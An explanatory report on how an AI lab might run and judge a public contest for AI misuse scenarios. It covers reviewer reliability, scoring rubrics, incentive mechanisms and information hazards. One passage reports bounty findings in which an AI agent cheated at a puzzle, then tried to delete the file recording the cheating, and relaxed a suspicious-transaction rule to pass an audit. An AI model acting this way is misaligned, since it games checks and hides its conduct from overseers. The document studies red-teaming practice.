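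Grant reviewers do no better. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the reliability of the average score ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, which researchers often call good. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found much better agreement in a European Union programme that usually had three experts per proposal. But those reviewers were judging conventional research proposals, many of them strong, so a lab shouldn't count on the same agreement about imaginary attacks.

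The lab will have to pay for several judges, because training them or correcting for harsh ones would remove little of their disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues found that removing every reviewer's habitual harshness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most disagreement came from how a particular reviewer read a particular application. Reviewers whom funders had picked for their expertise disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, while reviewers with a duty to read in depth disagreed about 6% less. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and examples of what each score means to help only a little.

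Discussion does little to make separate panels of judges agree. At NeurIPS, the correlation between committees rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 between the first and final scores, even though reviewers had discussed the papers and read the authors' replies. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, describes an earlier study in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals. After discussion, the panels' scores agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. Another study that Wang cites found that discussion raised agreement within panels but lowered it between them. Panel members may be following whoever speaks first or most confidently.

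The lab could find more judges by asking entrants to score one another's entries. Some astronomers who apply for time on the ALMA radio telescope score one another's proposals, and *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) reports that they agreed about as well as panel members did before discussion. But in a misuse contest, peer scoring would spread dangerous material among strangers, who would also gain by marking down their rivals.

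Panels are better at rejecting bad work than at ranking good work. According to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81% to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of this gap is arithmetic, since two people who reject almost everything will mostly agree on rejections. It still makes sense to use few judges for the first cut and more for the final ranking.

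### How experts treat unfamiliar ideas

Averaging scores from more judges removes errors that differ from judge to judge, but it can't remove a prejudice they share. The best evidence of such a prejudice comes from a medical school that asked for research ideas on hormone-related disease. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 junior and senior researchers. The researchers scored each proposal out of ten without knowing who had submitted it, producing 2,130 scores.

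Researchers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, with a gap of about one point between the closest and most distant readers. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more faults, and their analysis suggests that experts are also better at telling good proposals apart. An air traffic controller will therefore probably mark an aviation scenario lower than a banker would. If only some entries have a judge from the relevant field, those entries are at a disadvantage, so the lab should give every finalist exactly one such judge.

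The most novel proposals also scored lower. The researchers measured novelty by how many pairs of a proposal's medical keywords had never appeared together in the literature. In a straight-line estimate, the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points below the least novel, although scores actually rose with a little novelty and then fell for the most novel fifth. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, so the very novel proposals may have been worse. If they weren't, the judges shared a bias against them, and adding more judges would not have helped.

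Judging is even harder when reviewers are busy. Piezunka and Dahlander's *Distant Search, Narrow Attention* (2015) covers 922 organisations that received 105,127 suggestions from outsiders. The organisations paid less attention to unfamiliar suggestions, and the effect was stronger when they had more suggestions to review. Piezunka compares this to clearing a full inbox by answering the easy messages first. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, he advises organisers to seek perhaps 100 ideas from very different people instead of 10,000 from anyone.

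This conflicts with the case for a large field, which assumes that someone reads every entry properly. The organisations were choosing suggestions to act on, often under pressure to act on a fixed share of them. But the lab's first-stage readers only have to reject entries that are known, excluded or plainly impossible. They will still get tired, so the lab should limit each reader to about 60 forms a day. If 3,000 forms arrive, it should hire more readers rather than ask the same two to hurry.

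One response to this prejudice is a golden ticket, which lets a single judge rescue an entry that the others would reject. Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected, measuring success by later citations. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, choosing those with the highest average scores would have produced a mean citation percentile 7.75 points higher than choosing those with one unusually keen reviewer. The second method did about as well as a lottery.

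Citations are a crude measure of quality, and Wang could verify them for only about 70% of the papers. Programme directors at ARPA-E, an American energy research agency, tend to fund proposals that reviewers disagree about, and Wang notes that the projects they fund do not perform significantly worse in the short term. A judge in a misuse contest may also know a fact that the other judges don't, while a keen reviewer of a paper may only like the topic. The lab should therefore let a lone supporter demand a check of the disputed fact, but not award a prize alone.

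*Conservatism Gets Funded?*, which Wang cites, shows that negative information from one reviewer has a disproportionate effect on a group's evaluation. Its evaluators scored feasibility, impact, innovation and expertise separately, without knowing who the other evaluators were. The lab's judges should likewise score alone and submit their scores before seeing anyone else's.

### A rubric with separate scores

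A single overall score doesn't show why judges disagree. One judge may give a 3 because the attack wouldn't work, and another because it would work without AI. Only separate scores show that they found different problems. The invented lab uses four scores, each with descriptions of what the numbers mean.

| Score | Novelty | Plausibility | Harm | Added harm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The list has the same hard step and the same way past it | At least one step is impossible | A successful attack would fall short of the damage threshold | The attacker would do as well without AI |
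| 3 | One of the two differs, but a small change to an existing test would cover it | This attacker would probably fail, or would prefer an easier crime | It would pass the threshold only with luck | AI saves some time or money |
| 6 | One of the two differs, and the lab needs a new test | This attacker has a fair chance and a reason to try | It would probably pass | AI replaces help that would be hard to find |
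| 10 | Neither is on the list | Every step has a public precedent, and such attackers have a strong motive | It would almost certainly pass | The attacker could not get past the hard step without AI |

The two staff members who compare finalists with the known-scenario list score novelty, because outside judges can't see the list and could only score whether an idea was new to them. The outside judges give the other three scores. The harm score measures how confident they are that the attack would pass the threshold, not how large the disaster would be.

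The lab then has to combine the scores, and the method can decide the winner. Consider three invented score sheets:

| Entry | Novelty | Plausibility | Harm | Added harm | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacular | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 32 | 2,000 |
| Strange | 9 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 31 | 2,916 |
| Steady | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 26 | 1,764 |

Adding the scores makes Spectacular the winner, even though the judges think it would hardly ever work. Multiplying them makes Strange the winner. If the lab requires at least 5 on every scale, only Steady qualifies.

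Expected damage is a probability times a loss, but the scores are neither, so multiplying them doesn't give expected damage. An attack that scores 6 for plausibility may be 50 times as likely to succeed as one that scores 3. Multiplying also gives too much weight to small errors at the bottom of a scale. If the judges had given Spectacular 3 for plausibility instead of 2, it would have won with a product of 3,000.

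High thresholds have a similar fault. An entry that deserves exactly 5 for plausibility will score below 5 about half the time because of judging error alone. Strange may have missed the threshold for that reason. Very novel entries are the most likely to lose a point or two unfairly.

The invented lab sets low minimum scores and ranks the entries that meet them by total points. An entry needs a novelty score above 0 and an average of at least 3 on each of the other scales. The total is the sum of novelty, plausibility and added harm, so the harm score counts only toward the minimum. Strange gets 22 points and Steady 19, while Spectacular is eliminated. Including novelty in the total also offsets some of the prejudice against unfamiliar ideas. The lab publishes the minimum scores and the ranking formula before the contest opens.

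### Methods that need no right answer

Researchers have designed ways to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. The simplest is to pay people whose answers match, but this discourages them from reporting what they think others don't know. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but writes only "lynx" because she doubts that her partner knows the species. In a contest, a nurse who knew that hospitals often skipped a certain check would keep quiet for the same reason.

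In 2004, Dražen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum, an attempt to solve this problem. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer, and answers that are more common than predicted are rewarded. Suppose ten judges must say whether hospitals often skip the check. Three are nurses, who say yes but predict that only 30% of the panel will. The other seven say no and predict that 10% will say yes. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. That mean is about 14% for yes, so each nurse scores ln(0.30/0.14), or about 0.77. Everyone who said no scores about −0.18. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

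The method should reward honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the check is often skipped therefore expects that answer to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts. The method can also reveal knowledge that only a minority has, which an ordinary vote would hide.

But the scoring would reward the three just as well if, instead of being nurses, they had all read the same mistaken article, because they would give the same answers and predictions. If nobody on the panel knew about the skipped check, nobody would say yes and the method would not detect it. The theory also works best with many respondents, while a contest panel has only a handful.

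In peer prediction, judges give only their answers. The organiser uses one judge's answer to forecast another's, and pays the first judge according to how accurate the forecast is. Suppose the organiser knows from past contests that Ben finds an entry plausible 60% of the time when Ann does, and 20% of the time when she doesn't. If Ann answers "plausible", the organiser forecasts a 60% chance that Ben will answer "plausible" too. If she answers "implausible", the organiser forecasts a 20% chance that he will answer "plausible". Ann's payment is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast.

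When Ann finds an entry plausible, an honest answer earns her 0.76 on average and a false one 0.60. When she finds it implausible, an honest answer earns 0.84 and a false one 0.68. She should therefore tell the truth, provided Ben does. But if both agree to call every entry implausible without reading it, each earns 0.96 every time, which is more than they would earn by reading the entries and answering honestly.

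In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into independent groups and reward each person for predicting another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to research a question carefully, the best way to predict their answer is to research it too.

Reciprocal scoring has done well in tests. In one experiment, 1,284 people worked on ten forecasting tasks. Those under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those paid according to what actually happened, and both groups were more accurate than people with no such incentive. Lehmann points out that participants had to predict a separate team of "superforecasters", people with excellent records, not another group like their own. The experiment therefore shows that trying to predict good forecasters helps, but it does not show that two ordinary panels would forecast honestly if each were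 scored on predicting the other. In a second study, expert forecasters used reciprocal scoring to rank 13 American policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19, and Karger and colleagues think the ranking held up well in hindsight.

Karger and colleagues also discuss how the method can fail. Everyone might settle on a lazy answer such as zero, though this is less likely if the forecasters know that at least one of them always works hard. Someone with private information might also ignore it because they expect the other team not to have it. Karger and colleagues reply that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. For a team of five, that chance is 59%. The calculation also assumes that each member has an independent 10% chance, which is wrong for a fact known only to hospital staff if the panel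 is made up of engineers.

Forecasts are hard to interpret when no answer is available to check them against. In one existential risk tournament, forecasters estimated the risks and also predicted one another's estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the top fifth at predicting others put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for those in the bottom fifth. Among subject experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. People who are better at predicting others' views may judge the risk better, or they may just hold more conventional views. A panel looking for overlooked dangers should worry about the second possibility.

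*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for judging how insightful an explanation is, which is close to what a misuse contest needs. But Lehmann reviewed over 25 methods of this general kind and concluded that he could not yet recommend them for science, policy or business. The evidence for them is sparse and weak, and an incentive can't work if people don't understand it.

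The invented lab pays its judges a flat fee because they have little reason to lie. It borrows one question from these methods, asking each judge to predict the average plausibility score the others will give. If a judge gives an entry 8 and predicts an average of 3, she probably believes she knows something the others don't, so the lab asks her what it is and checks it.

### Partial checks

A lab can't cause a financial crisis to test a scenario, but it can often test one step, and the choice of step matters. Suppose an attack has five steps, four with a 90% chance of success and one with a 10% chance. The whole attack then works about 6.6% of the time. A test showing that one of the easy steps works raises that figure to only 7.3%, while a test showing that the hard step works raises it to 66%.

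Entrants who volunteer a proof of concept will tend to demonstrate an easy step, because that is what they can manage. Under the brief, finalists already explain where their plan would most likely fail and what the lab could safely measure, so the lab's engineers can start with those answers. For a fraud scenario, they might measure how well a model imitates the style of a company's letters, using consenting participants. For a hospital scenario, it may be enough to ask three pharmacists in different cities whether a certain check exists.

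An organiser can encourage honest forecasts by paying judges for accuracy when the truth will eventually come out, and Lehmann notes that this still works if the organiser checks only some of the forecasts. The lab can ask every judge how likely each proposed test is to succeed, test some of the entries, and pay a small bonus for accuracy on those. It should choose a few of the tests at random, because otherwise nobody would test the entries that judges dismissed, and judges who dismissed one wrongly would lose nothing for the mistake.

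The lab risks favouring scenarios that are easy to demonstrate. A programmer can show working software in an afternoon, while a nurse may have no lawful way to demonstrate what happens on a ward on a busy night. Turtayev and colleagues required entries to run inside a software container, and all nine winners were tasks for an agent in a software environment. In one, the agent cheated at a puzzle and then tried to delete the file that recorded its cheating. In another, it relaxed the definition of a suspicious transaction to pass an audit check. The container made these cases easy to confirm, but it also limited what people could enter. The organisers didn't try variations of the prompts themselves, so even a confirmed case might depend on the prompt's exact wording.

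The lab should not treat the lack of a demonstration as evidence against a scenario. A successful test can raise the plausibility score for the step it covers, but it should not earn separate points. The category prizes also help, since a hospital scenario mostly competes with other hospital scenarios.

A lab with more money could fund feasibility studies for the few best entries, as DARPA planned under Improv. A study would help someone with a good idea but no equipment compete with the programmer. The invented lab has already committed its $250,000 to prizes, so it would have to pay for any study from its testing budget.

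### AI models as judges and forecasters

A model can score 300 entries in minutes, so organizers may be tempted to use one as a cheap extra panel. Researchers have begun to try models on real funding decisions. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), for example, reuses data from a well-known study of peer review. These results are hard to interpret because the human scores are also unreliable. If one reviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.3, even a model that ranked the proposals perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.55 with them. A model with a much higher correlation would be reproducing the reviewer's mistakes.

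Running the same model many times improves reliability less than adding independent judges, because the runs share many of their errors. Suppose one run has a reliability of 0.3 and half of its error recurs in every run. Five runs would then have a reliability of 0.42, not the 0.68 given by the Spearman-Brown formula, which assumes independent errors. No number of runs would raise it above 0.46. Models from different companies would share fewer errors, but they learned from much of the same text. They may also give higher scores to the kind of scenario that a model would write.

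AI systems have a more impressive record in forecasting. By the summer of 2026, the best were roughly level with teams of professional forecasters on questions about the next few months. Developers can train and test them on thousands of questions whose answers are now known. No similar collection exists for misuse scenarios, so success at forecasting elections or prices doesn't establish that a model can tell a real danger from a convincing story. It is better evidence that a model could forecast what the lab will soon learn from a partial check.

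Models are most useful for narrow questions that come with evidence, like the log checks in Turtayev and colleagues' bounty. The invented lab asks a model to list the factual claims in each long entry, look for public sources that contradict them, and name the step most likely to fail. The model also gives scores, which don't count towards the result. If its score differs from the panel's average by more than four points, a staff member reads the model's reasons.

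Before giving the model's scores any weight, the lab can have it score old scenarios from the lab's own list that engineers have already tested. If the model can't tell which dangers turned out to be real, the lab should ignore its scores. The lab can test human judges the same way, as long as they don't already know the results.

### The procedure for 300 entries

At the first stage, two readers separately review each form, and the lab rejects an entry only if both would reject it. If each reader wrongly rejects 20% of good entries and their errors are independent, the lab loses 4% of the good entries. It would lose 36% if either reader could reject an entry alone.

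The 60 finalists then send long entries and have interviews. Two staff members give the novelty scores, and three judges score each entry on the other scales. Four more judges then score the 25 best entries, so each of those has seven judges. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.56 for the first round of scores and 0.75 for the second. The second figure is optimistic, because the remaining entries will be closer in quality and so harder to separate.

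Engineers next test one step in each of 15 of the 25 entries: the 12 with the highest scores and three chosen at random from the rest. The lab sends the judges the results, along with answers to any disputed questions of fact. Each judge can then revise their scores, working alone and giving a written reason for each change.

| Step | Entries | People per entry | Time per person | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
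| Read the first-stage forms | 300 | 2 | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Compare finalists with the list | 60 | 2 | 10 minutes | 20 |
| Interview finalists | 60 | 2 | 15 minutes | 30 |
| First scores | 60 | 3 | 20 minutes | 60 |
| Extra scores | 25 | 4 | 20 minutes | 33 |
| Test one step | 15 | 1 | 8 hours | 120 |
| Revise scores | 25 | 7 | 5 minutes | 15 |
| Total | | | | 298 |

This comes to about an hour per entry, or roughly $30,000 for 300 entries at $100 an hour. If all 300 people submitted a long entry and seven judges read each one, the reading would take 700 hours before any testing. With a panel of 14, each judge reads about 20 long entries, which takes less than seven hours.

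The top two entries may still be too close to separate. If one judge's total out of 30 is typically off by three points, the gap between two seven-judge averages has a standard error of 1.6 points. When the top two are less than 1.6 points apart, the lab asks the seven judges who haven't read an entry to score it too. This reduces the standard error to 1.1 points and takes under five hours for the pair, which is little time given that first prize is worth $80,000 more than a category prize.

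## Handling dangerous entries and deciding what to publish

When the judges finish, the invented lab will have a set of attack plans ranked by how well they would probably work, with engineers' notes on which steps succeeded in tests. Because a criminal could use the same ranking, the lab has to decide before accepting any entries who may read them and how much of them anyone may publish.

### Information hazards

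An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that could help someone do harm. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) distinguishes the risk of spreading specific data, such as a bomb blueprint, from the risk of spreading a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs. He also describes an attention hazard, which arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already public. Because there are countless ways to do harm, an attacker "faces a vast search task" in finding the best one, and publicity can shorten the search.

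Publishing only the titles of entries can save an attacker time, even though the titles contain no method. Suppose he can look into one possible attack a week, and five of the 200 he can think of would work. If he takes them in random order, he will need about 34 weeks on average to reach the first that works. If a lab publishes ten titles and four of those attacks would work, he can start with those ten and will need about two weeks on average.

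Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that when an attack needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to find does the most damage if it gets out. They also suggest that information is especially dangerous when it can replace something attackers lack. On the invented lab's form, entrants explain which step stops the attacker today and how AI gets past it, so the most useful answers are also the most dangerous.

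The danger of publishing a scenario also depends on the attackers. A few sophisticated attackers will probably think of an easy idea themselves, so publishing it helps them little, but a large number of unsophisticated ones may never think of it on their own. A simple scenario for the brief's Attacker A, the lone amateur, may therefore need more secrecy than a complicated one for the group with a trained member.

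### The case against secrecy

The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, favored openness in a report on future biological threats. It thought that restricting the flow of information was unlikely to reduce the risk of misuse and would make it harder for society to protect itself, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *National Academy Views Biosecurity, Access to Information*. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* quotes a 1982 argument that free communication lets other scientists verify or debunk a finding.

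Lewis and colleagues describe a case that supports both points. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They withheld its genetic sequence for safety, which slowed work on a treatment by limiting the number of groups that could take part. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins, so the secrecy had probably also hidden a mistake.

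A lab that keeps its winning scenarios to itself could do the same. Its engineers can test what a model does, but they can't change how a hospital checks prescriptions. They may also misunderstand how those checks work, and nobody outside the lab will correct them.

The biosecurity experts interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* disagreed over whether current practice was too cautious or not cautious enough. *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* describes a very different attitude among computer security researchers, who find flaws, publish demonstrations and distrust anyone who tells them not to look. Much of the difference comes from how easily defenders can fix a flaw. A software company can often send out a patch within weeks, but a biological weakness may have no patch at all, as Millett (2024) points out in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*.

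Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing information in the way that most favors defenders over attackers. For a misuse scenario, that usually means telling the people who can fix the weakness before telling the public.

### How a contest adds to the danger

While Schneier's 2006 contest was still open, he received emails from people who thought their ideas were too terrifying to post publicly. Some would not share them even with him. Others accused him of helping terrorists by giving them ideas.

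The most careful people, those in the first group, kept their ideas back because the contest was held in a blog's comments. A sealed form would probably have persuaded some of them to share their ideas. Schneier replied to the second group that execution is the hard part. That argument is weaker for an AI lab, which is asking specifically for cases where AI makes execution easier.

The prize also produces attack plans that would not otherwise exist. On the earlier estimate, 300 entrants will spend a total of about 2,500 hours thinking of ways to do harm. Only seven can win a main prize, and the other 293 will still have their plans. Bostrom notes that anyone who gets a good idea will be tempted to share it, and a losing entrant may also want to show that the judges were wrong. If 5% of the losing entrants post their entries online, about 15 attack plans will become public.

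### What entrants send and who reads it

The simplest protection is to keep working instructions out of the entries. OpenAI did not ask for this in its 2023 form. The invented lab does in its brief, but entrants need to know where an outline ends and instructions begin. An entry may say what a step achieves and why it is feasible, but not how to carry it out. In the brief's example of forged concert tickets, an entrant could write that a colour photocopier can copy a ticket well enough to fool a steward, but should leave out the settings and the type of paper.

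Judges can usually assess plausibility from such an outline and its public sources. If they need more, an interviewer can ask the author about a single step and record only whether the answer was convincing. The two-stage form also helps, because a reader who finds a summary dangerous can tell its author not to write the long version. The lab should still pay that finalist the usual $500 and judge the entry from the interview. Otherwise, entrants will learn to make their summaries sound harmless.

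OpenAI also asked for a direct link to a PDF, so entrants had to post their scenarios online, where anyone who found the link could presumably read them. Submitting answers through the lab's own encrypted form is safer. Entrants' names and occupations belong in a separate file that the judges can't open.

Inside the lab, each person should see only the entries they need. Suppose 30 people work on the contest and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking what they can read, through carelessness or malice. If everyone can read everything, any given entry has a 14% chance of getting out. If only seven people can open it (two who compare it with the known-scenario list, two interviewers and three judges), the chance is 3.4%. Restricting access also limits how much any one judge could leak, since each sees only about 20 of the 60 entries.

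The scores need more protection than most of the entries, because a thief could use them to choose which plan to try first. The lab can store the scores separately under entry numbers. It uses AI models to group nearly identical entries and check facts, so it must keep the entries out of training data. Otherwise a later model might learn the scenarios and repeat them to users.

### Urgent entries

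Some entries are too urgent to wait for the judges' review. An entrant may describe a weakness that someone could exploit immediately, or an attack that the entrant seems to be planning. If nobody reads the entries until the review, a warning that arrives on the first day will sit unread for three weeks.

One reader should therefore skim each form on the day it arrives. With 300 forms over six weeks, the reader would skim about seven a day, which is 15 minutes' work, though the last day will be much busier. The reader passes anything urgent to a named manager who can change the model's safeguards, contact an affected organisation or call the police. OpenAI similarly lets its safety and security bounty teams pass reports to each other, so a researcher who picks the wrong programme doesn't have to start again.

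Warning an outside organisation can expose the person who sent the entry. GitHub, the software-hosting company, says in its bounty terms that even non-identifying information can put a researcher at risk. It may give an affected company the substance of a report without identifying details, but only after notifying the researcher. The invented lab does the same, unless waiting to notify the entrant would endanger lives. An urgent entry stays in the contest, since nobody should lose a prize because the threat they reported was urgent.

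### Confidentiality and the author's right to publish

OpenAI promised in 2023 to publish novel entries, but it now requires non-disclosure agreements for its biology bounties. For its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI invited a vetted list of people and reviewed other applicants on their affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. The agreement covered all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the same restriction. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the scheme a permanent private programme with rolling applications and doubled the top reward.

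In 2024, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI held an open call offering $500,000 for difficult questions to test AI models. The Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* barred several dangerous subjects.

| Call | Who could take part | Subject limits | Secrecy | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Challenge, 2023 | Anyone | None on the form | None on the form | $25,000 in credits |
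| Humanity's Last Exam, 2024 | Adults | No weapons questions or virology | Questions not publicly available | $5,000 |
| OpenAI biology bounties, 2025 | Vetted applicants and invitees | Biology and chemistry only | Everything, including findings | $25,000 |
| OpenAI biology bounty, April 2026 | Vetted applicants and invitees | Biology only | Everything, including findings | $25,000 |
| OpenAI private programme, from July 2026 | Accepted applicants | Biology only | Non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |

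Full secrecy makes sense for a method of getting dangerous biological answers out of a model. But an agreement that covers findings presumably covers failures too, so outsiders can't learn how many skilled people tried to defeat the safeguards or how close they came.

In an open contest, a strict confidentiality agreement would put off the people the lab most wants, such as a customs officer with a 300-word idea who won't hire a lawyer to read a contract. It would also do little to restrain anyone who meant harm. The invented lab asks first-stage entrants only to keep their entries private until the results, as its rules already require. The 60 finalists accept a one-page promise to also keep private what the lab tells them about its models and safeguards.

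Entrants need to know what they may disclose after the results are announced. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reports that AI researchers are often unsure whether to release their findings or methods. Some share them only with close contacts, so the work is harder to reproduce and the public hears about it late.

Computer security uses a fixed deadline for disclosure. Millett cites America's cybersecurity agency, which may disclose a flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. A deadline puts pressure on a slow company, but it is a bad rule for a weakness that nobody can fix in time. However, if the lab could forbid publication, it could suppress a scenario that embarrassed it.

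The invented lab lets all authors discuss their general argument once the results are out. Anyone who wants to publish a full entry sends it to the lab first. The lab then has 30 days to object to particular passages and must give reasons. If the author disagrees, someone outside the lab decides, and reviews any ban every six months. Authors who don't win have the same rights, and the lab tells them so in the rejection letter, because a frustrated author might otherwise post the entry without sending it to the lab.

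### Legal protection and eligibility

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies offer good-faith researchers a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbor, which protects their accounts from suspension. Companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Contest entrants need the technical safe harbor at least as much as the legal one, because they might well ask a chatbot suspicious questions while preparing a misuse scenario.

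But a criminal could also claim to be entering a contest. The lab should therefore leave its model's refusals and monitoring in place, and offer verified entrants a quick appeal to a person if the system suspends them. Longpre and colleagues suggest a transparent appeal as one option. Their other option, letting universities or non-profits authorise researchers' accounts, would be of little use to a nurse working alone.

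A company can copy much of the legal wording. HackerOne (2026) launched a standard statement for AI research in January. It says in its guidance that protection should apply by default, that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and that it should not withdraw protection afterwards. The invented lab adopts these terms for writing entries and for permitted work with its own model.

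A lab cannot promise entrants that third parties won't act against them. GitHub, for example, warns researchers that it cannot bind third parties. An entrant could still lose her job for describing her employer's weak safeguards, or break the law by testing them. Millett adds that the law on weapons of mass destruction is very different from the law on computer misuse, so people used to seeing few prosecutions in computer security should not expect the same leniency in biology.

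The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* required entrants to confirm that they were not disclosing anyone's confidential information without permission. That rule makes sense for exam questions, but it would deter many nurses from entering a misuse contest. The invented lab instead asks them to describe a common practice without naming a workplace or copying internal documents. "Small clinics often skip this check on busy nights" gives a judge enough information without identifying a specific clinic to attack.

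The same terms limited entry to people over 18, barred the organisers' staff from winning, and ruled out awards to teams under sanctions or on American terrorist lists. Organisers also have to check each country's contest laws. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), which offered $500 in credits for reports of harmful outputs, was void in Brazil, Italy, Vietnam and Quebec, among other places. The invented lab checks sanctions lists when it verifies identities, before people spend hours on entries it can't pay for. These checks keep payments legal but don't show whether an unknown entrant means harm.

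### Five levels of publication

An organiser can publish nothing, everything, or something in between. Publishing more gives defenders more to work with, but it usually helps attackers too. The choice also affects what people submit to the next contest.

| Level | Defenders | Attackers | Future entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Can't act or judge the contest | Gain nothing | May doubt that anyone read the entries |
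| Themes and counts | Learn what worries people | Gain very little | See which themes are crowded |
| Titles | Know roughly where to look | Have a shorter search | May imitate the winners |
| Redacted summaries | Can look for the weakness | Get the idea | See what a good entry contains, and may copy it |
| Full text | Can build a test and check the reasoning | Get the whole plan | See exactly what judges reward |

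Themes and counts are almost always safe enough to publish. The hypothetical lab reports how many entries it received, how many fell into each of the seven categories, how many were new, and how the scores were distributed. Weedon wanted OpenAI to explain which risks it prioritizes and why, and a lab can do much of that in general terms.

In 2023, OpenAI published only the titles of winning entries. A lab can check how much a title gives away by showing a strong model the title and the brief in 100 separate sessions. If 30 of the completed forms contain the winner's hard step and the way past it, but only two do when the model sees the brief alone, the title reveals too much and needs to be vaguer. If the model finds the scenario just as often without the title, withholding the title protects very little.

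An obvious gap can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary may infer that a concealed idea is valuable. The title missing from OpenAI's list of winners invites that kind of curiosity. If one of the invented lab's seven titles has to stay secret, the lab withholds all seven and publishes only each entry's category.

The lab can publish redacted summaries once the people responsible have fixed the weakness. Until then, it sends the fuller version privately to those who can use it, such as a hospital association or another AI developer, and asks them whether the scenario is accurate. This gives the lab some of the outside checking that was missing in the botulinum case.

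Publishing entries in full suits contests where they are fairly harmless. Turtayev and colleagues, for example, invited others to try variations of the prompts in their published dataset. A lab has less reason to publish complete plans for attacks on hospitals. Entries that are kept private can still win prizes, as Humanity's Last Exam allowed for questions in its private set.

The lab should settle these rules before the contest opens. In 2011, an American advisory board recommended against publishing two papers on bird flu after the experiments were finished and one of the virologists had spoken about his work at a conference. Lewis and colleagues warn that such late arguments draw attention to the information people want to hide.

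### Subjects to leave out of an open call

Some subjects are too dangerous even with all these controls. A lab should exclude a subject if a good outline would be a large part of the attack, the damage could be enormous, and nobody could fix the weakness quickly. Biological weapons meet all three conditions. Chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons come close enough that a lab gains little by making exceptions, and storing detailed entries on them may also create legal problems.

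Other organisers have set similar limits. Humanity's Last Exam barred questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as on cyberweapons and virology. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous skills in hacking, chemistry and biology, but in its 2024 public bounty it asked only for tests of autonomous systems and tools for running AI agents.

It is harder to decide whether to accept scenarios involving computer attacks. Excluding them would rule out many scenarios about banks, power grids and hospitals, including two of OpenAI's winning titles. The invented lab accepts outlines of such attacks but bars working code and any unrepaired flaw in a named system. Anyone who finds such a flaw should report it to the system's owner. The lab also bars any material that is illegal to possess.

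If the contest brief doesn't name the excluded subjects, the lab would receive entries that it doesn't want to hold. Naming them could draw attention to them, and Lewis and colleagues mention that American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin its own programme. But public lists of AI dangers already include these weapons, so a mention in the brief would add very little.

A few people will send such entries anyway. The first reader should stop reading as soon as the subject is clear and pass the form to one named specialist. The specialist decides whether it contains an urgent warning, then deletes it or moves it to a more secure system. If the lab wants ideas on these subjects, it can invite a few vetted specialists to discuss them in person, pay them for their time, and keep the notes off the contest's computers.

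## Checking whether the contest found anything new

A lab should decide what would count as success before the contest opens, because after paying out $250,000 it will want to believe the contest worked, and a generous reader can find a new idea in almost any 300 entries. The invented lab publishes three measures with the brief: how many distinct scenarios were missing from its known-scenario list, how many new tests or safeguards follow within a year, and how many entries turn up in real misuse within two years. It will call the contest a success if it gets eight new scenarios and four new tests.

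### Three measures and their flaws

The lab can count the scenarios missing from its list as soon as judging ends, but the count depends on the list as much as on the entries. A lab with a short list will find more new scenarios than one that first used AI models to generate scenarios from its brief, even if the second lab had better entrants. A new scenario may also be useless, so the invented lab counts only entries that meet its minimum scores.

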